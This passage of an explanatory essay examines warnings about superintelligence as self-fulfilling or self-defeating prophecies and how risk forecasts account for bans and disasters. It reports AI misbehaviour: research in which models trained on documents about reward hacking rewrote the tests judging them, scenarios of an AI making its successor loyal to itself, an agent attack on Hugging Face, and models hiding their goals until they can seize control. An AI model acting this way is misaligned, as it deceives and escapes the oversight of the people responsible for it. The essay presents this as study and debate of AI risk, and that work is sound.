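The philosopher Hans Jonas defended such warnings in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that when a technology could do enormous and irreversible harm, people should give predictions of disaster more weight than predictions of benefit. He also thought it would be very unjust to mock alarmists if things turned out well, because they speak in order to prevent the disaster and their warnings might be the reason it didn't happen.

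The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy builds on Jonas but thinks warnings usually fail because people know a catastrophe is possible and still do not believe in it. *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* recounts Primo Levi's attempt to explain why many European Jews refused to believe in industrial extermination even on the platform at Auschwitz-Birkenau. Levi quoted an old German adage that things whose existence is not morally possible cannot exist. Dupuy considers this capacity for blindness the main obstacle that a prophet of doom has to get around.

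Dupuy blames it partly on people picturing the future as a tree with many branches. As long as some branches avoid the catastrophe, avoiding it doesn't seem urgent. His remedy, "enlightened doomsaying", is to regard the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future and to act from that standpoint. He set it out in a 2002 book that also criticises the more familiar precautionary principle as limited, if not self-contradictory, as Delannoy notes in a review. The aim is to predict catastrophes "so that they will not come true", a phrase of Dupuy's quoted in the review *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'*.

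According to Patheos' *The Jonah Paradox*, Dupuy calls the resulting puzzle the Jonah paradox, after both Hans Jonas and the biblical prophet. God orders Jonah to announce that Nineveh will fall in forty days. Jonah first runs away, but when he finally delivers the warning, the city's people repent and God spares them. On Dupuy's reading, Jonah ran away because he foresaw this and did not want to become a false prophet.

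A prophecy that presents doom as certain and is certain to be heeded has the same structure as the ban example. If Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall, the Ninevites repent and it survives, but if he announces that it will survive, nobody repents and it falls. Dupuy's solution is to leave a small chance that prevention fails. If repentance worked 95 per cent of the time, Jonah could correctly announce a 5 per cent chance of destruction, provided that the Ninevites repented as thoroughly as they would if destruction were certain. But people who reacted that strongly to a 5 per cent risk would not need enlightened doomsaying, which Dupuy proposed because people don't react that way.

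The alternative is to announce certainty while believing the probability is 5 per cent, which is dishonest and probably does not work for long. Audiences will discount what a prophet says once they know he exaggerates for their benefit. Certainty may also make people give up, because a ban would be pointless if superintelligence will arrive and kill everyone regardless. Yudkowsky and Soares's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids both problems by stating with certainty what would follow from building superintelligence while leaving open whether anyone will build it. Dupuy might reply that the "if" lets readers ignore the danger by assuming that somebody will stop the builders in time.

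### Telling a good warning from a false alarm

Suppose governments ban AI++ and no catastrophe happens. People who never believed the warning will call it a false alarm, and those who issued it will say it prevented a catastrophe. Neither conclusion follows, because a complete ban would have had the same result whether or not AI++ was dangerous.

When people take partial precautions, years without a catastrophe are weak evidence against the warning. Suppose someone thinks the warning is equally likely to be right or a false alarm. If it is right, the chance of catastrophe is 60 per cent without precautions and 10 per cent with them. If it is a false alarm, the chance is zero. After no catastrophe occurs, the probability that the warning was right should fall from 50 per cent to about 29 per cent if nobody took precautions, but only to about 47 per cent if people did.

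In a passage quoted by Simmons (2016) in *Reasoning the Disaster*, Dupuy writes that a catastrophe that did not occur still counts as a possibility, since it will always be true that it could have happened. This is correct for real dangers, and it explains why preventing a disaster does not refute the person who warned of it. But no disaster follows a false alarm either, so telling the two apart requires other evidence.

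Merton suggests comparing places where people acted on a belief with places where they dropped it. White trade unionists in the United States excluded Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Exclusion left many Black workers with few jobs except those of strikers. In industries where unions later admitted them, Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared, which showed that exclusion had been causing the behaviour used to justify it.

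The same kind of comparison casts doubt on part of the alarm about the year 2000. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide to prevent failures when 1999 ended. Italy, Russia and South Korea did relatively little to prepare and had few serious problems. This suggests some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary, though these countries also benefited from software that others had already repaired.

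The warning about the ozone layer is much better supported. Chemists predicted in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone. In 1985 researchers reported a hole over Antarctica, and aircraft measurements two years later found ozone disappearing where reactive chlorine was abundant. Governments agreed to phase the chemicals out, and the layer has begun to recover. Scientists didn't need the full disaster to confirm the warning, because they had observed both the mechanism and some of the damage.

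Comparing countries is mostly impossible for a warning about AI++, because if one superintelligence could kill everyone, no country could serve as the untreated case. The ozone kind of evidence is still possible. If people warn that capable systems will pursue goals in ways nobody authorised, researchers can look for this behaviour in weaker systems. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was an example outside the laboratory. It supports the part of the warning about unauthorised behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a more capable system would want to kill people, or could.

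Developers can also relax a precaution gradually and watch for harm. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, such as mass-produced fake news. It released larger versions in stages, reported no strong evidence of misuse, and published the full model that November. The fear turned out to be exaggerated for that model. This method works only if mistakes are small enough to correct, which is plausible for GPT-2 but much less so for AI++.

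It helps if people who give a warning say in advance what should be observable before the catastrophe and what would lead them to withdraw the warning. A warning that AI will seem perfectly safe until it becomes superintelligent could be true, since a capable system might hide its goals until it was strong enough to act on them. But no observation before AI++ could count against that warning, so the case for it would have to depend entirely on theory.

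### Warnings that brought founders and money to AI

Several AI companies owe their existence partly to warnings about AI, an uncomfortable parallel to the Oedipus myth. Shane Legg had written about the dangers of superintelligence before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. He and Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, one of the company's first investors, through the Singularity Summit, a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute.

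OpenAI followed in 2015. That May, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google, which had bought DeepMind, to do it first. Both men had publicly described superhuman AI as a grave threat. In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees worried about safety left to found Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who had funded research on existential risk for years, led its first investment round, which raised $124 million.

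Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AI of roughly human level across most tasks). He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had a motive to say this about a critic, but the history supports much of it.

A warning that superintelligence is dangerous also implies that it is possible, and many people pay more attention to the possibility than to the danger. Others, like Altman, accept the danger and still decide to build. The same warning could therefore raise the chance of AI++ while only founders and investors believe it, and lower that chance once voters and governments believe it too.

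It is hard to judge how much sooner AI++ will arrive because of these warnings. Faster chips, more data and the success of neural networks in image recognition in 2012 would have attracted money to AI anyway. Google bought DeepMind because its research looked valuable, and other companies were already recruiting the same kind of researchers. The warnings may have had more effect on who leads the field and how its leaders talk about risk than on when the technology became possible. They are self-fulfilling in Merton's sense only if the danger would not have existed without them.

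### Training AI on texts about dangerous AI

Language models learn from text that includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about how AI might deceive people. A model that learns from such text that AI assistants deceive people might be more likely to do so when asked to act as one. The researcher Alex Turner discussed this possibility in a March 2025 essay on "self-fulfilling misalignment".

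Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested a related idea in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The researchers trained models on artificial documents that discussed whether Anthropic's Claude models tend to do this, without demonstrating how. Models trained on documents saying that Claude does it then did it more themselves. Further training like that used for commercial models removed the most serious behaviour, such as rewriting the tests that judged the model's code, though some subtler effects seemed to remain.

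In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment that controlled what text about AI their models were trained on from the beginning. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. One model trained on ordinary web text. A second trained on the same kind of text, filtered to remove most discussion of AI, along with fictional villains such as HAL 9000. Two more trained on unfiltered text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents showed AI systems choosing misaligned actions in one case and aligned actions in the other.

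The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. They based the scenarios on writing about AI safety, including *AI 2027*, in which a system called Agent-4 tries to align its successor, Agent-5, to itself. In the matching scenario, the model chooses whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The artificial documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether the effects would spread to situations outside the documents.

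| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

The two results about misaligned AI are less alarming than they appear. Adding about five billion tokens on misaligned AI raised misaligned choices by six percentage points in the situations the documents covered and had no effect in others. Removing text about AI had a larger effect, but the filter took out about 9 per cent of the training text, including much that was neither a warning nor about misalignment, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from removing warnings. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so scores of 45 and 51 per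 cent may partly reflect small models with no strong tendency either way.

The good examples had a much larger effect, which extended to situations the documents had not covered. Tice and colleagues then put all four models through the same further training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also ended up better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in later training. However, when they added the documents about misaligned AI only near the end of the main training, the harm could outlast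 the further training.

Choosing between two written options is very different from sabotaging a real project, and the models were far too small to carry out complicated plans. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the training with different random starting points, and they left out the reinforcement learning that leading companies now use heavily. The artificial documents also show AI systems choosing the misaligned action and giving reasons for it, whereas most warnings present that choice as a disaster.

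If the effect holds for the largest models, developers can correct it more easily than writers can. Adding documents about well-behaved AI worked better than removing the bad examples, and it lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points on average. Companies could therefore offset the influence of books like Yudkowsky and Soares's without anyone having to stop writing them. An author who kept quiet to protect the training data would give up the chance to persuade voters and governments, and developers could not make up for that loss.

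## How philosophers and forecasters handle catastrophe and restraint

Two people who expect the same future can publish very different numbers if only one accounts for disasters and bans. Readers often can't tell whether a writer has included them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating "P(doom)", a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Each person's figure combines judgements about how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard alignment is and how well governments will cope.

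### Leaving the probability open

Chalmers never estimates how likely defeaters are, even after Prinz predicted doom. Chalmers explains that he set out the argument so that anyone who rejects the singularity must be clear about which premise they reject. The "absent defeaters" clause serves that purpose, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether superintelligence will arrive.

People who estimate the probabilities themselves can easily forget AI, because a list of supervolcanoes, asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war looks complete without it. Estimates based on past centuries would miss whatever AI adds to the chance of a pandemic or a war. People can also overlook motives for restraint. In 2004 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued for preventing the development of human-level AI for the sake of the AI systems themselves, since early ones would probably have serious design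 flaws and might suffer terribly. A ban for that reason would be a defeater even if nobody thought AI was dangerous to people.

### Surveys that assume undisrupted science

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). One question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is at least close to Chalmers's AI+. The instructions were to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the combined answers gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047.

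A war or pandemic that closed the laboratories would be a major negative disruption whether or not AI caused it, so the instruction seems to exclude early AI-caused catastrophes. A ban is harder to classify because it would stop only one field of science, and its supporters would not call it negative. The phrase "Think feasibility, not adoption" excludes laws against using the machines, but a law against developing them could keep them from becoming feasible.

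The ambiguity can change a respondent's answer substantially. Suppose she holds the beliefs in the earlier example, where AI++ has a 0.8 chance if no defeater occurs, and the defeaters are restraint (0.20), an early AI-caused catastrophe (0.10) and everything else (0.05). If she thinks the instruction excludes bans as well as the other defeaters, her answer for AI++ is 0.8. If she thinks it excludes everything except bans, her answer is 0.8 × 0.65/0.85, or about 0.61.

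Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the estimate even more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that every *occupation* would be fully automatable by 2116. That is 69 years later than the date for every task, although a machine that did every task better than people could presumably do every job.

The 2016 and 2019 surveys set a different condition for questions about danger. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence "will at some point exist" (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They then divided 100 per cent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. Their answers therefore exclude every future in which a ban lasts or an early disaster ends AI development.

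People who quote these results tend to leave out such conditions. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites the 2016 survey as a sign of optimism about human-level AI without mentioning its assumption that science continues undisrupted. He also cites Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, in which the median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Leaving out the assumption does little harm to Thorstad's argument, because he grants that AI may approach human intelligence and attacks the claim that explosive growth would follow. The omission would matter more to a government that used the dates for planning.

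### Forecasts at full speed

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, assumes in its 2026 forecasts that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. This assumption excludes restraint, since even a six-week voluntary pause makes progress slower than is feasible. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 have therefore already violated it, though only by weeks.

What the condition implies about catastrophes is less clear. If an AI-caused war destroyed the chip plants, the survivors might still be developing AI as fast as was technically feasible, even though progress would be very slow.

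A government can use a full-speed forecast to estimate how little time it might have if nobody slows down. It is not a prediction of when AI will actually arrive, unless the forecaster also thinks restraint is very unlikely.

### Estimates that count everything

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance of one from unaligned AI at one in ten. These are his best guesses about what will happen, so they allow for people responding to the dangers. He expects this response to halve the total risk, which would otherwise be about one in three. If the response also halves the risk from AI, that risk would be one in five without it.

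Ord supports the AI figure partly by citing a typical expert view that AI has about a 50% chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within the century. If that view comes from surveys that assume science continues without disruption, he would have to lower the probability before using it in an estimate that takes everything into account, including possible disruption.

Forecasting websites also ask questions with no stated exclusions. Metaculus, for example, asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. A forecaster who expects a ban should therefore give a later date. She should also allow for companies that build such a system and keep it secret, since secrecy would delay the announcement but not the technology.

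Bales and colleagues quote the Metaculus forecast as of January 2024, 2032, beside the expert survey's 2047. Only the Metaculus question allows for disasters and bans, so all else being equal it should have the later date, but its date is 15 years earlier. The Metaculus forecasters may have expected much faster technical progress, had in mind a system that is easier to build, or given little thought to bans.

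An open question may still fail to capture catastrophes, because nobody will be around to score the forecasts if everyone dies. In the earlier example, AI++ has a probability of 0.52 and the early AI-caused catastrophe has a probability of 0.10. If that catastrophe would end the scoring, a forecaster who wanted the best score would answer as though it could not happen, and would give AI++ a probability of 0.52/0.90, or about 0.58.

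### Danger without countermeasures

In her 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Ajeya Cotra argues that takeover is likely if companies race to train the most powerful models they can, using human feedback on a wide range of tasks. She assumes that they take care that the models behave well from day to day but do little about less familiar dangers, such as a model that behaves well only until it can seize control.

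Her conclusion assumes that people don't take the countermeasures, so it is not a forecast of takeover. They may take them, perhaps after reading essays like hers, and an overall probability has to average over both cases. Suppose AI++ has a 0.6 chance of causing a catastrophe without countermeasures and a 0.15 chance with them, and that there is a two-thirds chance people take them if AI++ arrives. The average is 0.3. Multiplying it by the 0.52 forecast for AI++ gives a 0.156 chance of catastrophe, while using 0.6 instead of the average would give 0.312, double the correct figure.

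### A ban as one of four ways to survive

Restraint gets a probability of its own from the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years. Science might never produce AI powerful enough to destroy humanity, which they call a technical plateau, or people might ban the research, a cultural plateau. If powerful AI does arrive, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight). On this model, AI destroys humanity only if all four fail:

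P(doom) = P(T) × P(B | T) × P(A | T, B) × P(O | T, B, A)

T, B, A and O stand for the *failure* of the technical plateau, the ban, alignment and oversight. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the result for several imaginary people. The middle columns give the chance that each safeguard succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
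| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.6% |

Small differences multiply, so the optimist's and pessimist's final figures differ by a factor of 6,561. (The paper also considers someone who puts each chance of success between 0.05 and 0.25, and gives the resulting range as roughly 24 to 81 per cent. The lower figure should be 32 per cent.)

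Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist unreasonable and think P(doom) is at least 5 per cent. They point out that even someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 per cent chance of saving humanity needs at least 75 per cent confidence in alignment or oversight to get P(doom) below 5 per cent.

Their "extremely powerful" AI need not be AI++. Millions of human-level systems that controlled weapons and much of the economy might destroy humanity. A ban on superintelligence that allowed human-level systems would not be a cultural plateau in their sense, so their figure for a ban is not the probability of a defeater before AI++.

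They doubt that a ban would last for thousands of years. People disagree about whether AI is an existential threat, and companies and governments want its benefits. Even if everyone agreed about the danger, each developer would bear only part of the risk it created and could expect its rivals to continue. A ban also gets harder as economies come to depend on AI.

They take seriously the possibility that an accident could lead to a ban. The accident would have to be large enough to alarm people without destroying humanity, be clearly caused by AI, and involve a system with no easy fix. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was clearly caused by AI but didn't meet the other conditions. It did little damage, and OpenAI could treat it as a security fault to repair, so the short pauses that followed are about what one would expect from these criteria.

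Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, think mass unemployment is a more promising route, because job losses are harder to dismiss as a technical fault and labour movements can organise across borders. In their response, Cappelen and colleagues say that labour unrest has usually only delayed machines, as with the Luddites in the English textile industry. They mention New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, as an exception, but doubt that angry workers in the United States would have much influence on Chinese AI policy.

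Sterri and Skjelbred also point out that a temporary ban could give researchers time to solve alignment. This complicates the calculation, because a ban that collapses after fifty years counts as a failure even though it may have made alignment much more likely. The probability of alignment after a failed ban is therefore an average over futures with fifty extra years of research and futures with none. The extra years might also achieve little, since a movement driven by fear of job losses might oppose alignment research too.

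### Svarc and Dung on the calculation

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc argues that Cappelen and colleagues give too little reason to doubt that powerful AI would leave humanity alive. Nation states also have goals that conflict with those of many people, but we wouldn't conclude from this alone that they will destroy humanity. Wanting some power also doesn't imply wanting unlimited power. Svarc gives the example of a father who needs some resources to look after his children but doesn't always benefit from more. To show that AI would destroy humanity, one would have to argue that doing so is the best way to achieve a wide range of plausible goals.

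Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to both points. They reply that peace between states depends partly on deterrence, which may not work against AI far more powerful than people. They also say they never claimed that alignment was very unlikely, only that there are reasons to think it less likely.

If Svarc persuaded the moderate optimist to raise the chance of alignment from 0.5 to 0.9, P(doom) would fall from 6.25 to 1.25 per cent. But if he persuaded everyone else too, support for a ban might fall because people no longer thought it necessary. If the chance of a ban fell from 0.5 to 0.1, P(doom) would be 2.25 per cent. That is still much lower than 6.25 per cent, but the reduction is a fifth smaller than it would be if the chance of a ban stayed at 0.5.

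In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Dung (2025) objects that there may be more than four ways to survive. For example, several powerful AI systems with different goals might prevent one another from taking over. A fifth safeguard with a 0.5 chance of success would halve the moderate optimist's P(doom) to about 3.1 per cent. Dung therefore treats the method's result as an upper bound. Adding up the probabilities of particular routes to catastrophe gives a lower bound, because the list may omit some routes. He recommends using both methods.

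Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that they have missed much. Their figure may not be an upper bound either. They acknowledge that the United States and China could fight a nuclear war over an AI race without anyone building powerful AI. Their four safeguards do not cover that case, so anyone who wants to include it in the total has to add it separately.

### Errors in combining estimates

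The table shows how each method handles the two defeaters that come from AI's dangers.

| Estimate | Early AI-caused catastrophe | Safety-motivated restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers: singularity conclusion | Excluded | Excluded |
| Expert surveys: dates | Probably excluded | Unclear |
| AI Futures: dates | Unclear | Excluded |
| Ord: one in ten | Counted, if existential and due to unaligned AI | Counted |
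| Metaculus: dates | Counted, though scoring may discourage it | Counted |
| Cotra: danger of takeover | Not estimated separately | Assumed absent |
| Cappelen and colleagues: P(doom) | Partly left out | Separate probability |

The most common error is to multiply a forecast that assumes no defeaters by an estimate of danger and treat the result as the overall probability of a catastrophe from AI++. If AI++ has a 0.8 chance absent defeaters and a 0.3 chance of causing a catastrophe once it exists, multiplying the two gives 0.24, which is the chance of a catastrophe from AI++ *if no defeater occurs*. If there is a 0.35 chance that a defeater occurs, the overall probability is 0.8 × 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.156.

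Multiplying an expert survey's forecast for machine intelligence by its estimate of danger doesn't give the chance of disaster by a given date. Suppose someone takes the 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, multiplies it by a 5 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes, and concludes that there is a 2.5 per cent chance of disaster by 2047. This overlooks that the first figure assumes undisrupted science and that the second concerns the long run, so the disaster could come centuries after the machines.

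The opposite error is to count restraint twice. The forecast of 0.52 already accounts for a 0.20 chance of restraint. Someone who multiplies it by 0.80 because governments may act, and then by the 0.3 danger, gets 0.125 instead of 0.156. Ord's estimate of one in ten already assumes that people will respond to the danger, so readers who lower it for that reason make the same mistake, unless they expect a stronger response than he does.

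A subtler error is to treat restraint and danger as independent when fear of AI drives the ban. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, AI++ has a 0.5 chance of causing a catastrophe, and frightened governments have a 0.4 chance of preventing AI++. If it is easy, the danger is 0.1 and nobody bans anything. On average, the danger is 0.3 and the chance of restraint is 0.20. If AI++ otherwise has a 0.8 chance and there are no other defeaters, multiplying the averages gives 0.8 × 0.80 × 0.3 = 0.192. The correct figure is lower:

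0.5 × (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.8 × 1 × 0.1) = 0.16

The bans fall in the futures where they are most needed, so AI++ tends to arrive when it is safer.

The connection can also work the other way. Suppose the uncertainty is about whether countries cooperate or race. Cooperative countries have a 0.4 chance of agreeing to a ban and would build AI++ carefully, with a danger of 0.1. Racing countries never agree to a ban and build it carelessly, with a danger of 0.5. The averages are the same as before, but the overall chance of catastrophe is now 0.224, because AI++ is more likely to arrive in the futures where countries build it carelessly.

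The formula that Cappelen and colleagues use avoids this error because each safeguard's probability is conditional on the earlier ones having failed. But people still have to supply the right numbers, so someone estimating the chance of alignment after a ban has failed should consider why it failed. If governments saw no need for a ban because AI systems were behaving well, alignment is more likely than if a race made agreement impossible.

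### Why 2050 and AI Futures' dates answer different questions

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050. To qualify, an AI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

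An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of such AI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. The 20 per cent chance of no agreement by 2100 can include bans, disasters and technical failure. Restraint can also push back the 2050 date itself. AI Futures' dates are much earlier but don't account for restraint.

A forecaster could give very different answers to the two questions without contradicting herself. Suppose she is certain that full-speed development would produce AI of the same standard in 2035. She gives a 35 per cent chance that nothing slows development, a 45 per cent chance that restraint delays the AI until 2050, and a 20 per cent chance that it does not arrive before 2100. Her full-speed date is 2035, but if AI arrives before 2100, there is only a 44 per cent chance that it arrives in 2035, so her median is 2050.

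This probably explains only part of the gap. The forecaster has to assume a 45 per cent chance of a fifteen-year delay, which is a lot to expect after pauses of a few weeks. AI Futures also forecasts some milestones, such as automated programming, that are easier to reach than the institute's standard. And the two groups may disagree about how quickly AI will improve. Asking both groups to date the same capability, first at full speed and then with every delay counted, would help measure that disagreement.

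### What an estimate has to state

A usable estimate specifies the event, the period, the defeaters it excludes and the response it assumes. "A 20 per cent chance of AI doom" specifies none of these. "A 20 per cent chance that AI++ causes human extinction by 2100, if no government restricts its development and no earlier disaster stops it" can be compared and combined with other estimates. It would also help to give a range and explain which assumptions change the result most.

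Even a precise statement may rest on weak evidence. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such forecasts are not good enough for governments to use. The same objection would apply to the invented figures here if anyone took them for real ones. Stating the conditions does not supply the missing evidence, but it lets a critic dispute one estimate, such as the chance of a ban, without disputing the rest.

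People deciding what to do also need different estimates from people who only want to predict. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues suggest that the probability of doom *given* a particular safety strategy may be more useful for decisions than the overall probability. In the earlier example, the overall probability of a later catastrophe is 0.156, which includes a guess that restraint has a 0.20 chance. If governments ruled out restraint, the probability would be 0.204. If they imposed a ban that never failed, it would be zero, though the risk of an early AI-caused catastrophe might remain. A government considering a ban should compare those two figures and weigh the ban's downsides, rather than rely on the 0.156, which depends on a guess about its own decision.
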